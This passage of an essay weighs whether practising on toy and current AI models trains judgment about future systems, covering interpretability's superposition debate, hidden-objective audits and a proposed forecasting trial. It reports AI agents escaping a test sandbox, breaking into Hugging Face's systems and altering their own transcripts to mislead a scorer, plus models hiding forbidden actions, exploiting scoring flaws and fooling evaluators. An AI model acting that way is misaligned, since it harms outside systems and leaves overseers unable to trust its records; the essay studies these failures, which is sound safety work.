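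- **Questions nobody asks:** An AI system designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly. Nobody thinks to ask whether people could turn it into a bomb.
- **Slow harm:** Leaded gasoline made engines run better, and a laboratory test would have had to run for decades to reveal the damage.
- **Choosing experts:** People who know little about a field can't easily tell its good practitioners from its bad ones, so they can't easily find better advisers.

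The last problem directly affects training in research judgment, because a beginner who learns by comparing opinions with a mentor will pick up the mentor's mistakes along with their skill.

Model organisms are a fairly good answer to the problem of hidden failures. Researchers who planted a deception know it is there, so they can test whether a method finds it. But they can only plant failures they have thought of, so model organisms don't help with cases like the fusion generator, where nobody thought of the failure in advance. Wentworth's division between cases where trial and error works and cases where it fails is too sharp. A problem that is invisible in a model's answers may be visible in its internal activity, so researchers can sometimes make trial and error work on a problem by building a better tool.

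An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how both sides could be partly right. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' own written reasoning. The agents had researched how to alter those transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR, one of the investigating organizations, found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out having missed better ones. People noticed the failure and could study it, as learning by trial and error requires, but some of the record they studied was false.

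Soares (2022) questions how much current and future systems overlap. *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* describes a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly become very general. Soares expects that the system's good behavior will not generalize in the same way, and that many of the properties that had kept it aligned will break. Elsewhere, Soares uses human evolution as an analogy. Natural selection favored people who had more surviving children, but it gave them desires such as hunger and lust rather than a wish for descendants. Once people were clever enough to invent contraception, they could satisfy their lust without having children.

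If Soares is right, a researcher could judge every current system correctly and still be badly wrong about the first one past the turn. Hubinger and colleagues propose testing models of gradually increasing ability, including saved copies from different stages of a single training run, and rerunning their experiments on each new generation. This plan is reasonable if abilities grow gradually, but it would help much less if the important change happened between two tests, or if a model became able to fool the tests at the same time as that change.

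The evidence since then does not clearly favor either side. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and describes AI systems that have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This fits Soares's claim that ability carries over to new situations better than good behavior does. But people discovered these failures while developers could still investigate them, and abilities have so far grown over many model releases instead of in one jump. Nobody can tell from the known failures how many others went unnoticed.

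In a more recent criticism, *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth argues that the larger danger from early powerful AI is alignment research that looks right but is wrong, and that people then rely on to build stronger AI. Practice at catching models that lie would be poor preparation for spotting such errors. Judging whether research is sound would be closer to the target task.

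### What became of superposition

The history of one idea shows how a result from a toy model can fare over four years. It began with a puzzle in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers had found that some single neurons, the small units that make up a network, responded to unrelated things. The most famous responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

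Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built tiny networks to study how this could happen. A network's activity at one layer is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Each "feature" the network represents has its own direction in that space. If all the directions had to be at right angles, a layer with two numbers could hold only two features. The toy networks had to store and recover more features than this limit would allow. When each feature was rarely active, they learned to use directions that were not all at right angles, which is called superposition.

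In one arrangement, five features share two dimensions, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. When one feature is active, the network also gets a partial reading for each of the others, equal to the cosine of its angle to the active feature. The reading is 0.31 for the two neighbors and −0.81 for the other two. The table numbers the features around the pentagon.

| Active features | Reading for 1 | For 2 | For 3 | For 4 | For 5 |
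|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Suppose the network treats any reading of 0.31 or less as zero. When only feature 1 is active, the output correctly shows feature 1. When features 1 and 3 are both active, the output shows only feature 2, which is inactive. Superposition therefore works well only if features seldom occur together.

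If real networks worked this way, a neuron would be the wrong unit to study, because each one would hold pieces of many features. The toy result encouraged researchers to build sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activity as a few features chosen from a very long list, then tries to rebuild the original activity from them. Researchers hoped that each feature would have one clear meaning.

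Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a language model's real activity at a single layer with the rebuilt activity usually left the model only about as good at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on its attempts to detect harmful intent in what users wrote. A simple classifier that directly used the model's internal activity was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of text, where classifiers built from a small number of autoencoder features did distinctly worse. By December the team had turned away from reverse-engineering whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that they now choose problems that matter directly for safety and measure progress on tasks with clear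 results. They write that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long chains of reasoning by agents in complex environments.

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, then questioned the original diagnosis. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) returned to the image model that had started the discussion, whose last layer had almost no understandable neurons. After ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that introduced superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because nothing later in the network uses that combination to recover the car. It was also the only such circuit they had ever seen.

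The claim is broader than its evidence. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

Two later studies support part of it more firmly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in a language model. From a description alone, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, when the alternative was random text. Such predictions test a description better than judging whether it sounds plausible. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons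 add to a model's output. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Inputs that seem unrelated can also share a sensible output. For example, one neuron added the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of a Gospel.

The toy model's result may still hold for a different part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads and adds to, but not in most of the neurons. The main toy network stored its features in a layer that only passed numbers along, with no thresholds, so that layer was more like the residual stream than like neurons. If Linsefors is right, the result carried over to the part of the network most like the toy,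 and the mistake was applying it to the neurons.

Results can also change with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each word or piece of a word to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A researcher who had practiced on the smallest model could reasonably predict that larger ones would be simpler or that they would be more complicated, depending on whether the share or the number seemed more important.

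Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described sparse autoencoders as "a valuable tool" in June. In December, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its main effort from fully explaining how models work to safety research that should be useful within 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), for example, turns a model's activity into a written description, then tries to rebuild the activity from that description. Researchers therefore still check an explanation by rebuilding what it explains, though they have lost much of their confidence in lists of features. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in its monitoring, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main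 defense.

Several of the people involved changed their minds in response to evidence, and the DeepMind team now tests its ideas sooner, which suggests that their judgment improved. But nobody compared them with similar researchers who had never worked on toy models. The feedback can also be slow. Cammarata reinterpreted a circuit from 2019 seven years later, and feedback that slow is not much better than what long-range forecasting provides.

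### Practice with known answers

Some exercises give feedback much faster. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The model's training data described flaws in the automatic scoring systems that developers use to train AI, and the model learned to exploit them. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

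The exercise tested whether teams could find a planted goal, but it didn't measure whether they improved with practice. To measure that, the researchers would have needed each team to audit several models, preferably with a control group that audited only the last one. The planted goal may also have left clearer traces in the training data than a goal that arose naturally would.

AI agents now do similar audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the text translator did better than those without it, and could succeed without seeing the training data. In January 2026, Anthropic tested whether its pre-release checks could catch models trained to sabotage the company openly, and reported that they could. These studies evaluated tools and procedures, and neither tested whether a human auditor who relies on such a tool would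 learn less from each case or learn faster by seeing many more cases.

*Research Taste Exercises*, by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, suggests quick ways to practice research judgment more generally. In one exercise, a researcher lists ideas, asks a mentor to rate them, and looks at where the two disagree. This takes an afternoon, whereas trying each idea might take months. But the mentor may be wrong, so a researcher can come to agree with the mentor more without becoming more accurate. Olah offered the exercises as advice and did not test them.

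In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues asked people to predict which of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting around a model's safety rules, had performed better in published experiments. On ideas about language processing, the 25 experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. An AI system trained on about 6,000 earlier comparisons was right 64.4% of the time on the same kind of question. Across all subjects, it was right 77% of the time on comparisons published after its underlying model's training data ended. On unpublished ideas, it was right 63.6% of the time.

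The experts' result is evidence against the premise that ordinary research experience improves judgment, but it is not conclusive, because researchers normally choose among ideas in their own specialty and can run a small trial first. The AI system's result is more encouraging, since it shows that thousands of checked examples can improve predictions about later work. The lower score on unpublished ideas suggests that some of the skill was specific to published ones.

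Of these exercises, only Wen's measured anything close to transfer, and it did so in a machine learner. None trained people on toy models or current systems and then tested how well they judged a later generation.

### What a transfer ratio would look like

Researchers could apply the transfer effectiveness ratio to this kind of practice. In an invented example, researchers who have not practiced on toy models need to make and check 40 predictions about current models to reach a set accuracy. A second group first makes 60 predictions about toy models and then needs only 28 about current ones.

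(40 − 28) ÷ 60 = 12 ÷ 60 = 0.2

Every five toy predictions save one prediction about a current model, so the practice is worthwhile if checking a toy prediction takes less than a fifth as long. If checking a prediction takes eight hours on a current model and one hour on a toy, the group spends 60 hours on toys to save 96 hours on current models. If the current model takes only four hours, the group spends 60 hours to save 48. AI agents that speed up experiments could make toy practice less worthwhile if they speed up work on current models more than work on toys.

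There may also be a point at which researchers should stop making toy predictions, which the average would not show. If the first 20 toy predictions saved nine predictions about current models and the other 40 saved three, those 40 would take 40 hours and save 24, even if each prediction about current models took eight hours to check.

The criterion in this example is accuracy about current models, which are themselves a surrogate for future ones, so a ratio of 0.2 would not show that the practice helps anyone judge a system in 2035.

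### Training on one generation and scoring on the next

Researchers can get one step closer by using the next generation of models as the target. A trial could run as follows:

1. Assign researchers at random to practice on toy models, to practice on current models, or to spend the same time reading published research.
2. Before a new model comes out, ask everyone to predict the results of the same experiments on it. One question might be whether a certain monitor will catch at least 90% of planted sabotage attempts.
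3. Run the experiments when the model is available, and score each person's probabilities.
4. Compare the scores with two simple rules, one that nothing will change and one that recent trends will continue.

The simple rules matter because many results probably stay the same from one generation to the next. Someone could score well by expecting no change, a habit that may lead to poor forecasts over longer periods. The organizers should therefore report separately on experiments whose results reversed. They should also include some questions that the researchers wrote themselves, since choosing what to ask is a large part of research judgment.

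Finding enough people would be hard. Probability training improved forecasters' performance by about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.6, a trial would need about 45 people in each group, and to detect 0.3 it would need about 175. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 experts in total. The trial should also cover models from several companies, because the answers to questions about a single new model are likely to share a cause, such as a change in how the company trained it.

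If the group that practiced on toy models clearly won, this would be the first direct evidence that such practice trains judgment about more advanced systems, but only for systems one generation ahead. If researchers kept 90% of the benefit with each new generation, they would have 59% left after five generations, or 17% if they kept only 70% each time. The organizers could estimate the rate by asking for predictions two and three generations ahead and scoring them once those systems exist.

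That estimate assumes that later steps resemble earlier ones, which Soares disputes. The trial also works only if someone knows the right answers, so it can include only experiments that are safe to run, on models whose behavior the organizers can measure correctly. A system that could fool its evaluators would corrupt the scores, and the researchers who had trusted it might score highest.
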